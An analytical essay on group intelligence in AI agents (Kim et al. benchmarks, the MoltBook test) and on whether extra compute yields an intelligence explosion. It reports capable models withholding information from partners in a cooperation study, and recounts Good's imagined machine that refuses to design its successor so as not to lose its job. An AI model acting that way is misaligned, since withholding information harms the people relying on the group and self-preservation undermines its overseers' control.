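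Halmes, whose supervisor was the Hernández-Orallo of the timed intelligence test, wanted to work towards an intelligence test for groups of machines. He replaced the agents' reasoning with a formula. An agent with ability α answers a yes-or-no problem of difficulty λ correctly with probability

P = 1/2 + 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2λ/α)).

If the problem has no difficulty, the agent is always right. As the difficulty grows, its chance of being right falls towards one half, the same as guessing.

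This makes it possible to work out how difficulty affects the value of extra agents. The table gives the results for eleven agents of equal ability who make independent errors and take a majority vote:

| Difficulty relative to ability (λ/α) | One agent | Group of eleven | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 98% | 21 |
| 1 | 62% | 79% | 17 |
| 2 | 52% | 55% | 3 |

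The group gains most on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems one agent hardly needs help, and on very hard ones the group has almost no knowledge to pool. Someone who tested groups only on very hard problems could easily conclude that group size doesn't matter.

Halmes admits that assuming independent errors is restrictive. Without that assumption, three agents who are each right 60 per cent of the time could be right anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent of the time as a group.

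His other interest was in how agents divide themselves between several problems without a manager. He borrowed a model from ants of the genus *Pheidole*, in which small workers look after the young and large ones mainly defend the colony. When the biologist E. O. Wilson removed the small workers, the large ones took over their job. In the model, each task has an urgency S, each worker has a threshold θ for that task, and the worker takes it on with probability

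S² ÷ (S² + θ²).

At an urgency of 1, a worker with a threshold of 1 takes the task half the time, while one with a threshold of 3 takes it a tenth of the time. If nobody does the task and its urgency rises to 3, the worker with the higher threshold also takes it half the time. Halmes made a problem more urgent when the group had recently done badly at it, so agents would move towards those problems. Like linked copies, the agents still need rules for this, but each agent can follow them by itself.

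Nader Chmait and colleagues tested groups of artificial agents more directly in *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (2016). They varied one factor at a time and measured how the groups scored in an interactive environment. They concluded that a group's score depended on all the factors together, and that groups of the same size could score differently because of how they were organised. A single curve of intelligence against group size would therefore be valid only for one kind of task and one way of communicating.

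### Five ways to organise agents

The largest controlled study of agents built on language models is the one by Kim and colleagues, in which some groups did far better than a single agent and others far worse. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six tests. They also compared five arrangements:

- A single agent does everything itself.
- Independent agents, normally three, work separately, and the system joins their outputs together without voting or checking.
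- A coordinator divides the work among three agents and checks and combines what they send back.
- Three agents debate with one another as equals, over three rounds.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to each other.

One model was no longer available for the last two tests, which left 260 combinations of model, test and arrangement. The table shows the average score of a single agent on each test and how the averages for two of the group arrangements compared with it. The changes are relative, so +80.8 per cent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

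| Task | One agent | Independent group | Group with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The average change across all the tests and group arrangements was −0.3 per cent. It is close to zero because large gains and losses cancel out, so it doesn't show how much performance changed on any particular task.

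Financial analysis suits a group because its parts can be done separately. One agent can read about regulation and the news while another searches company filings and a third considers the effect on operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another, and Kim and colleagues found that it tended not to look widely enough.

In the planning test, an agent makes an object in the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated group assigned one agent to the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the group spent its effort on messages about a three-step task. Even the best group arrangement did 39.1 per cent worse than one agent.

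Checking also matters. Agents with a coordinator failed to use established facts in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with roughly 16 to 25 per cent for single agents. But in 12.4 per cent of cases, hybrid groups failed in a new way, because agents misread messages or took on conflicting jobs.

The study also reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not how many more mistakes the groups made. The groups failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

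### Was the computing really equal?

Kim and colleagues say they gave each group the same total computing as a single agent, so three agents had to share what one could use alone. Every message between agents then leaves less computing for reasoning, which helps to explain why groups did worse on planning.

However, their figures cast doubt on the matching. The settings they list allow a single agent at most 10 steps, but three debating agents 27 steps between them and the three agents under a coordinator up to 45. They also report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 13.6 for hybrid groups, although the two had similar success rates, 47 and 45 per cent. Those figures can't all be right if both used the same number of tokens.

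If the groups did get more computing, their failure at planning looks even worse, because they failed despite the extra steps. Their gains on financial analysis also become harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may have come from the extra steps rather than from dividing the work. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the Stanford researchers concluded that the apparent advantage of groups of AI agents comes largely from using more computing, though with important exceptions.

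### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula with 20 terms to their results. According to the formula, extra agents tend to help when a single agent scores below about 45 per cent and to hurt when it scores above that. They attribute this to a good agent leaving less room for improvement while the overhead of coordination stays the same. If one agent already solves 80 per cent of the tasks, even a perfect group can add only 20 percentage points.

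The rule gave the right answer for 94 per cent of the 16 combinations of model and test in software repair and command-line work. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because each score came from only 20 problems and was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. The averages also include exceptions to the rule. A single agent already scored 62.9 per cent on office tasks, but having agents debate raised the score to 66.4. Adding a coordinator on command-line tasks lowered the score from an already low 34.4 per cent for a single agent to 27.8.

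The statistical case for the threshold is weak too. Results from one test resemble each other, so 260 results from six tests carry less information than 260 separate tests would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term measuring whether extra agents help less as the single agent improves was no longer significant (p = 0.105). They call saturation their most robust finding because another term, the single agent's own score, remained significant. But that term is positive, which on its face means only that groups also do better at what a single agent does well, not that they stop helping.

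The formula explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results not used to fit it, or 41 per cent with a better measure of the models' ability. A much simpler version, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36 per cent. The measurements of messages, overhead and errors therefore did very little to improve predictions of scores.

The formula was better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one in 87 per cent of the cases that Kim and colleagues had held back, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But when they tried it on three newer models doing web research, it wrongly picked the hybrid arrangement for all three. Hybrid groups scored 39 to 44 per cent, while the best groups scored 48 to 50. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, describes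 the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle, and the evidence supports little more than that.

Most of these groups had three working agents. Two models also worked in groups of up to nine. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then declined. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating groups peaked earlier, and groups with a coordinator gained little beyond five. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows as

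2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

where *n* is the number of agents. That comes to about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. Since they fitted this curve to small groups, the figure for ten is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, a fixed budget would leave each agent in a large group very little to think with.

### Two million agents

If organisation matters so much, a very large group of agents with almost no organisation should do badly. MoltBook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the network by planting ordinary-looking posts that contained problems to solve.

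They used a stricter standard than Woolley and colleagues. They counted a group as collectively intelligent only if it produced a better result than its best member working alone, and did so without anyone imposing a structure on the discussion.

The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that often power the agents on MoltBook, answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent correctly on their own. When the questions were posted on MoltBook, 98.4 per cent got no comments, and only 0.19 per cent got a comment with the right answer. Of the 35 questions that got comments, 11.4 per cent got a correct one, while the two models alone scored 14.3 and 20.0 per cent on the same questions. Of the comments, 76.5 per cent were superficial or irrelevant, often expressing praise or interest instead of working on the problem.

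In the next, much easier test, Li and colleagues posted 103 school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so that an agent had to read several of them to find the answer. Ninety-three problems got no reply from other agents. For the other ten, agents made 12 attempts, and 11 were correct. The society did poorly even at counting. Of 50 posts that invited agents to continue a sequence of numbers, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the others continued it correctly.

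The arithmetic result is the most informative because it separates ability from participation. Nearly all the agents who tried could combine the facts, but the society gave them no reason to try. People scrolling through a social network would also ignore most arithmetic problems from strangers, and that wouldn't measure what two million people could do together. The experiment is good evidence that having many agents isn't enough to produce a problem-solving group, but it is little evidence of what the same agents could do under better rules. Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, blaming sparse and shallow interaction rather than the ability of individual agents.

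Telling agents to cooperate may not be enough either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight language models worked in groups and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Groups using OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while groups using the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Several of the more capable models withheld information from their partners even though they gained nothing by it. Small incentives for sharing improved the results of models that withheld information, and explicit procedures roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill to cooperate.

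### Tokens per agent

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* tested groups of 1 to 32 agents on eight programming tasks. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents in seven of the tasks and at six in the other, which seems to give a definite answer to how large a group should be.

The number of tokens used per agent is a poor guide to the best group size, because a larger group can look more efficient by this measure while using more tokens in total. Suppose four agents use 80,000 tokens on a job and eight use 120,000. The figure per agent falls from 20,000 to 15,000, but the total rises by half. Adding agents that did nothing would lower the figure per agent further. In the experiment, total token use kept rising with group size.

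Token use also doesn't measure problem-solving, since a group that gives up at once uses very few tokens. To show that eight agents are more intelligent than four, or even more useful, the researchers would have to compare how well each group's programs worked. The curves with their lowest point near eight agents don't include that comparison.

The same study does measure quality when it compares ways of organising the work. It introduces a system in which a coordinator assigns specialised jobs and limits who talks to whom. On five programming tasks, this system completed 84 per cent of the required work, against 51 per cent for MetaGPT, an existing system with several agents, but it used four times as many tokens. Its lead was much smaller in a separate comparison where token use was about equal. There it scored 85.7 per cent, against 82.0 per cent for Claude Code, which represented ordinary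 single-agent programming, and took about a third longer.

### Changing the arrangement but not the members

The best evidence about organisation comes from cases where the same models work together in different ways. Kim and colleagues built mixed groups from GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-5 nano and gave them web research tasks. When one model coordinated and the other did the work, the groups scored 19 or 21 per cent, depending on which model coordinated. When the two models debated as equals, the groups scored 51 or 56 per cent, depending on the number of each model. The groups did not all contain the same number of each model, but they were similar in size, and a difference of at least 30 points is too large to attribute to one extra agent.

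Roles seem to matter less. In each of three pairs of models, the group did slightly better when the stronger model did the work and the weaker one coordinated, which is the opposite of how most companies would assign the jobs. The differences were only two to five points, so they could be due to chance.

A model's score when working alone can also be a poor guide to how well its copies do together. On web research, GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent alone and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 36 per cent. In the best arrangement for each, a group of GPT-5.2 agents scored 48 per cent and a group of Gemini agents scored 50 per cent. Working in a group raised GPT-5.2's score by about 3 points and Gemini's by about 14, although both models had the same score on the general index of ability that Kim and colleagues used.

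A tester can't work out how intelligent a group of copies is from their number, even when the tester knows exactly how good each copy is. The tester has to specify the rules by which the copies work together, and measure the copies and the rules as one system. In the experiments with people, Woolley and colleagues could only observe which groups happened to have good habits. An experimenter working with programs can write down those habits, change them and run the same group again, which can more than double the group's score.

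## Does adding only computing resources make a system more intelligent?

A system could keep all its rules and simply move to a bigger computer. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined something like this. He thought that a selfish machine might not wish to design a better machine to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself "by becoming larger". Good returned to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), with a science-fiction story about a machine that refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He wrote that even that machine could improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment".

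Suppose the new equipment consists only of processors and memory. The system can get as much of both as it can find and fill the memory with whatever it learns, but it can't change its program, including the rule by which it learns. Suppose also that it doesn't write better programs for other machines, because building a more intelligent successor would get around the restriction.

The restriction is not entirely precise, because a program can read instructions from memory and follow them, as Bostrom's poodles did with their tape. A system could therefore learn a new method, store it in memory and think differently without changing its program. I'll count such methods as part of what the system has learned.

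### Three uses for ten times the computing

Suppose the system spends an hour on each of 100 problems and solves 50 of them. It then gets ten times as much computing power, which it could use in three ways.

A system given only more computing resources could produce the same answers sooner. If the work divides perfectly, it spends six minutes on each of the 100 problems and solves the same 50.

It could also think for longer. If its program is an anytime algorithm, it can do ten times as much work in the original hour, and perhaps it now solves 65. Hutter points out that extra computing leads to more intelligent decisions only if the program uses it well. A simple chess program that considers 30 moves at every turn needs 30 times the computing to look one move further ahead, so a thousand times the computing lets it look only about two moves further. He says that with infinite computing,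 some programs find the best answer to simple, well-defined search or planning problems, but on more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, they stop improving before they reach it.

Finally, the system could use the extra computing to learn. Suppose it spends a month reading and practicing, then goes back to its old computer and solves 60 problems at an hour each. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected a machine that could read English to benefit enormously from the world's databases, and to grow "in a real sense in its understanding of the world". But extra processors don't supply anything new to read. Sandberg (2018) notes that communication and sensing are already at their physical speed limits, although they could still carry more information, and that fast decisions based on little data may be poor.

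The table compares these uses by three standards. An "hour of computing" means an hour's work by the original computer, which solved 0.5 problems per hour.

| Use of the extra computing | Solved with everything it has | Solved on the original budget | Solved per hour of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers sooner | 50, in a tenth of the time | 50 | 0.5 |
| Longer thought | 65 | 50 | 0.065 |
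| A month of learning | at least 60 | 60 | 0.6, or 0.009 including the month |

If intelligence is what a system achieves with whatever resources it has, then a system becomes more intelligent when it uses added computing power to think longer or to learn. Using that power to reach the same answers sooner makes it more intelligent only if it has a deadline or other problems to solve.

The first two gains disappear under a fixed computing budget, because the system can no longer use the new hardware. The gain from learning remains if the budget applies only to the test and the old computer has room for what the system learned.

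On the third standard, achievement per unit of computing, the system scores much worse when it thinks longer, even though it solves 15 more problems. That is a good reason to treat this standard as a measure of efficiency rather than intelligence. The figure for learning depends on how much the system uses what it has learned. The month of learning used 6,480 hours of computing, so the system would have to attempt 32,400 problems before its overall rate returned to 0.5.

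Someone could object that the month of learning added knowledge, not intelligence. This is reasonable if the system memorised facts, since its learning rule is no better than before. It is less convincing if the system learned a general method that also helps with unfamiliar problems. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) describes Chollet as viewing intelligence as capability per unit of input, where the inputs could include computing, data and built-in knowledge. On that reading, the 10 extra problems have to be weighed against the resources the system used during the month.

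### Is faster software any different?

The first use may add intelligence even though the answers stay the same. If unchanged answers meant no gain in intelligence, as Hutter points out, a faster program with the same input-output behaviour wouldn't be more intelligent either, although finding a better algorithm looks like such a gain.

Suppose two programs calculate the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a million. One performs 999,999 additions. The other multiplies 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halves the result. Both get 500,000,500,000, and they would also agree if the sum ended at any other positive whole number, but the second program seems cleverer.

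Someone who denies that faster hardware adds intelligence could reply that the advantage of better software grows with the size of the problem. The second program needs about three operations however long the list is, so it does roughly 333,000 times less work for a million numbers and 333 billion times less for a trillion. No single increase in hardware speed would match both. This difference is real, but it applies only to some software improvements. A programmer who makes a program run exactly twice as fast on every problem has achieved no more than a chip twice as fast would. Anyone who relies on this reply has to say that the programmer's work added no intelligence to the program, which seems acceptable.

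If the credit for a shortcut goes to whoever finds it, then, strangely, a system that improves itself by finding shortcuts never becomes more intelligent, however many it finds. Each discovery shows the system's intelligence, but the system must already have been intelligent enough to make it, and using the shortcut adds nothing further.

Faster programs also seldom keep giving the same answers, because people use the time they save. A chess program that judges positions twice as fast can examine twice as many before its clock runs out, and will probably play better. This may be why better algorithms look like gains in intelligence. But running the original program on a chip twice as fast would lead to the same moves as the faster program, so by this reasoning hardware deserves as much credit as software.

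Another possibility is to look at how the program works, as Block did with his lookup table. The short method uses a pattern, since 1 and 1,000,000 have the same sum as 2 and 999,999, and so on. Perhaps that is why it seems clever. But then its speed isn't the reason, since a table of ready-made answers could be just as fast without any insight. Chalmers and Legg and Hutter also measure intelligence by behaviour alone, and this reply gives that up.

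Chalmers later suggested separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms and then stipulating which ones count. The two programs show why that is hard, because the second has a better algorithm whose only effect is greater speed. The most defensible position is probably that some software improvements add intelligence because of the insight they contain, while others are no different from buying a faster chip.

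Writing in 2012, Hutter also concluded that machines with human-level general intelligence may still be a long way off if progress in AI research has come mainly from hardware, if speed is separate from intelligence, and if humans are "truly" intelligent. He admitted that this is "a lot of ifs".

### Was the ability there already?

When the system solves 65 problems instead of 50 with extra computing power, it may have gained an ability or only the means to use one it already had. Either description is consistent with Chalmers's footnote about resource limits, the same footnote that made the slow doctor hard to classify.

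In the main text of the same paper, he lists resource limits among the "defeaters", circumstances that stop a system from using a capacity it has. He says most feedback loops in nature slow or stop for lack of resources such as energy, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines more intelligent than humans.

The view that a shortage of computing power only hides a system's capacity greatly overrates crude programs. It implies that a system is just as intelligent before an upgrade as after it. A few pages of code that check every possible proof in turn would then count as a better mathematician than anyone in history, even on a laptop that will never get beyond very short proofs.

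We don't usually say that a mathematician has become less intelligent because she has run out of paper. But if a shortage of computing power means that the system lacks the capacity, it becomes more intelligent with every hardware purchase and less intelligent whenever a processor fails.

One compromise is to judge a system by the resources it could realistically get. Suppose a problem would take one processor 1,000 years and the work divides perfectly. A system that can rent 1,000 processors can solve it in a year, so it seems fair to say the system already has that capacity. If the problem requires checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, the system could never buy enough processors. The drawback of this compromise is that the same program could have a capacity in a rich country and lack it in a poor one. That is odd if the capacity belongs to the program alone, but much less odd if it belongs to the program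 together with its circumstances.

Getting the processors may also take ability. A system that earns the money to rent a data centre, or persuades somebody to lend it one, must have had the skill to do so before it got the extra processors.

### Games with a best player

More computing power can improve a system only if there is something left to improve. In Hutter's world of noughts and crosses, a program can easily learn a perfect strategy by playing against itself, and after that more computing power can only make it choose its moves faster.

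Chess has a perfect strategy too. The slow program in the fourth section, which follows every line of play to the end, could find it by marking each ending as a win, a draw or a loss and working backwards, assuming both players always choose their best move. This method is called minimax. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

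Chess is the most favorable case for a system that can only add computing power. On a small computer, a minimax program can look only a few moves ahead and then has to estimate which positions are promising. On a larger computer, the same program can look further ahead and will usually play better. With enough computing power, it would play perfectly.

Hutter nevertheless says that progress of this kind concerns only the speed of algorithms, which he doesn't equate with intelligence. That seems wrong for a player with limited time to move, because she makes better moves and can beat opponents she used to lose to.

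He also argues that intelligence in a chess world has an upper limit. Once players reach it, he says, they can differ only in speed and in the information available to them. In chess both players see the whole board, so speed is the only possible difference. In a world with hidden facts, one perfect reasoner could still do better than another because it had seen more.

Hutter thinks the real world may have such a limit as well. Universal intelligence can't exceed the score of AIXI, and no program that a computer can run will reach that score, though programs could keep getting closer. He doubts that humans are near this limit but can't rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to it.

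Changing the scale can make progress towards a limit look like an explosion. If *I* is a score between 0 and 1, Hutter considers replacing it with

1 ÷ (1 − *I*).

A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 then becomes a rise from 10 to 100, and a perfect score becomes infinite. He finds the original scale more plausible, since a perfect chess player doesn't seem infinitely more intelligent than a nearly perfect one.

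Ord gives a similar example in which the new scale has a practical meaning. If *I* is the chance that a system gets each task right, the same formula gives the average number of tasks it attempts up to and including its first mistake. That average is 100 for a system that is right 99 per cent of the time and infinite for one that is always right. A system could be perfectly reliable on a limited set of tasks without being infinitely intelligent. Ord says much the same about METR's time horizon, which could in theory become infinite while the system still lacked creativity or needed far too many examples to learn anything new.

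A small gain near the limit could still matter a lot. Hutter suggests that a tiny advantage might decide which agents survive, just as a fraction of a second decides who wins a race. He admits the analogy is weak.

### Infinite computing in four years

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. Chalmers says that in principle either could happen without the other.

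The usual example of a speed explosion is the series of doublings in the second section. The designers run on the computers they improve, and all the doublings together take four years. The familiar wording comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. People often credit the series to Solomonoff, but his 1985 essay contains a different calculation.

Solomonoff supposed that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, whether human or artificial. If *c* is the size of the whole research community, with the human part counting as 1, it grows at the rate

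d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Here *A* is about 0.173, which gives the four-year halving time when *c* is 1. *R* is yearly spending on artificial researchers. When *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has.

In this model, *c* becomes infinite after 4.62 years if *R* is 1, after 11.11 years if it is 0.1, and after 21.51 years if it is 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.) Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the artificial researchers making computing cheaper. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would eventually stop applying, but he thought a hundredfold growth in research capacity was very likely.

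In these equations, the artificial researchers become cheaper and more numerous, but their program doesn't improve, so each reasons as well as the first one did. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff gave a reason to expect more from a single large machine. He said it is better to have "two experts in the same head" than two in the same room, because people can exchange only a little of what they know through speech. The parts of one machine could share everything, so *n* times the computing power might produce much more than *n* times the science.

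The groups of AI agents in the previous section often lost more from communicating than they gained, but this is weak evidence against Solomonoff because they exchanged written messages, the kind of narrow channel he wanted to avoid. A more serious problem is that the system's fixed program may have no way to combine what all the parts know.

Good thought the machine's design would matter as well as its speed. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his estimate that computers would probably reach a million times the brain's pulse speed. He still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a huge number of parts working at once.

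The four-year series may be unrealistic even as a forecast of speed. *Sustained Strong Recursion* guesses that if Intel's chip engineers had much faster or slower computers on their desks, the time to the next doubling would change from 18 months to perhaps 17 or 19. The series assumes that the engineers themselves think faster, not just that they have faster tools, but engineers who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for factories to make their chips. Ord adds that past improvements in chips required more and more researchers and money.

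### Good's argument with a fixed program

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and he concluded that there would then be an intelligence explosion. Chalmers divides the argument into three steps:

1. There is a machine more intelligent than its human or artificial creator.
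2. Unless something prevents it, each such machine creates another that is significantly more intelligent.
3. Enough of these steps lead to superintelligence.

A system that can improve itself only by adding computing power could still satisfy Good's premise about design. It might design the world's best processors and use them to build itself a much bigger computer. But if more speed isn't more intelligence, the result is the same mind on better hardware, and the second step of Good's argument fails in the first round of improvement.

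If the extra computing also leads to better answers, the system may get through the second step several times, because those answers could include better processor designs. It can continue only if what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis is true, meaning that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers that the thesis might fail because, for example, a 10 per cent increase leads to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. No later generation would then be more than about 21 per cent above the starting level.

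Chalmers thinks real progress could avoid this because he expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing better methods. In his reply to commentators, he says that a single method is unlikely to lead all the way from human-level machines to superintelligence. His reason doesn't apply to a system with a fixed program, which may learn new methods and store them in memory but can't improve the rule by which it learns them.

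Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible if the amount of computing power stays fixed, even if the algorithms improve. On his view, more computing power is probably necessary for one, although it may not be sufficient.

The system could also cause an intelligence explosion under a definition based only on results. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Running the same program on a big enough computer would qualify if it made the program that capable. Chalmers allows that a large increase in speed, together with a limited increase in intelligence, would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

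### When do small gains add up?

Many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion use the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

where *A* is a system's ability and *k* is a constant. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* becomes infinite within a finite time. Ord observes that recent versions often let *A* stand for how efficiently a system uses computing. They are then models of what he calls an "efficiency explosion", and don't show that the system becomes more intelligent.

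He also objects that real improvement comes in steps. Somebody has to design, build or train each new system before it can help with the next. He calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that ability becomes infinite within a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in ability add up without limit.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so infinitely many generations can't pass in any finite time.

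A minimum generation time has the same effect. Suppose nobody can produce a new processor generation in under six months. The four-year series then begins with steps of 2, 1 and 1/2 years as before, but every later step also takes half a year. After four years there have been four doublings, so the computers are 16 times as fast rather than infinitely fast. After ten years they are about 65,000 times as fast, compared with 32 times if every doubling had taken two years. Growth can therefore be extremely rapid without becoming infinite, and Ord considers this the more likely outcome.

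His second condition is more important for a system that can only add computing. Suppose such a system went through the ideal four-year series, and each doubling of its computing added the same amount to its ability, roughly as extra tokens did in AISI's hacking tests. Each extra processor would add less than the one before, but the gains would still add up to infinite ability after four years. Even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would be enough. Diminishing returns therefore prevent a speed explosion from becoming an intelligence explosion only if the gains shrink fast enough to have a finite total, as they do in Chalmers's example and in a game of chess with a perfect strategy.

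Ord expects real systems to reach some such ceiling, and lists several:

- Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world, and can lose an unfair game.
- A system can use only the matter and energy within reach, and the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars.
- The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer.
- The best possible neural network may make much worse use of a computer than some other kind of program would.
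- The available data may leave out much of what the system needs to learn.

More hardware can help with some of these limits, at least for a while. A system that designs its own processors could replace silicon with something better. But a system whose program is a neural network can't exchange that program for a better kind, and extra processors won't supply missing data.

Ord also doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's methods good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training systems on tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. He says that performance may stop improving on tasks without a reliable automatic way to rate answers, however much computing power the system has.
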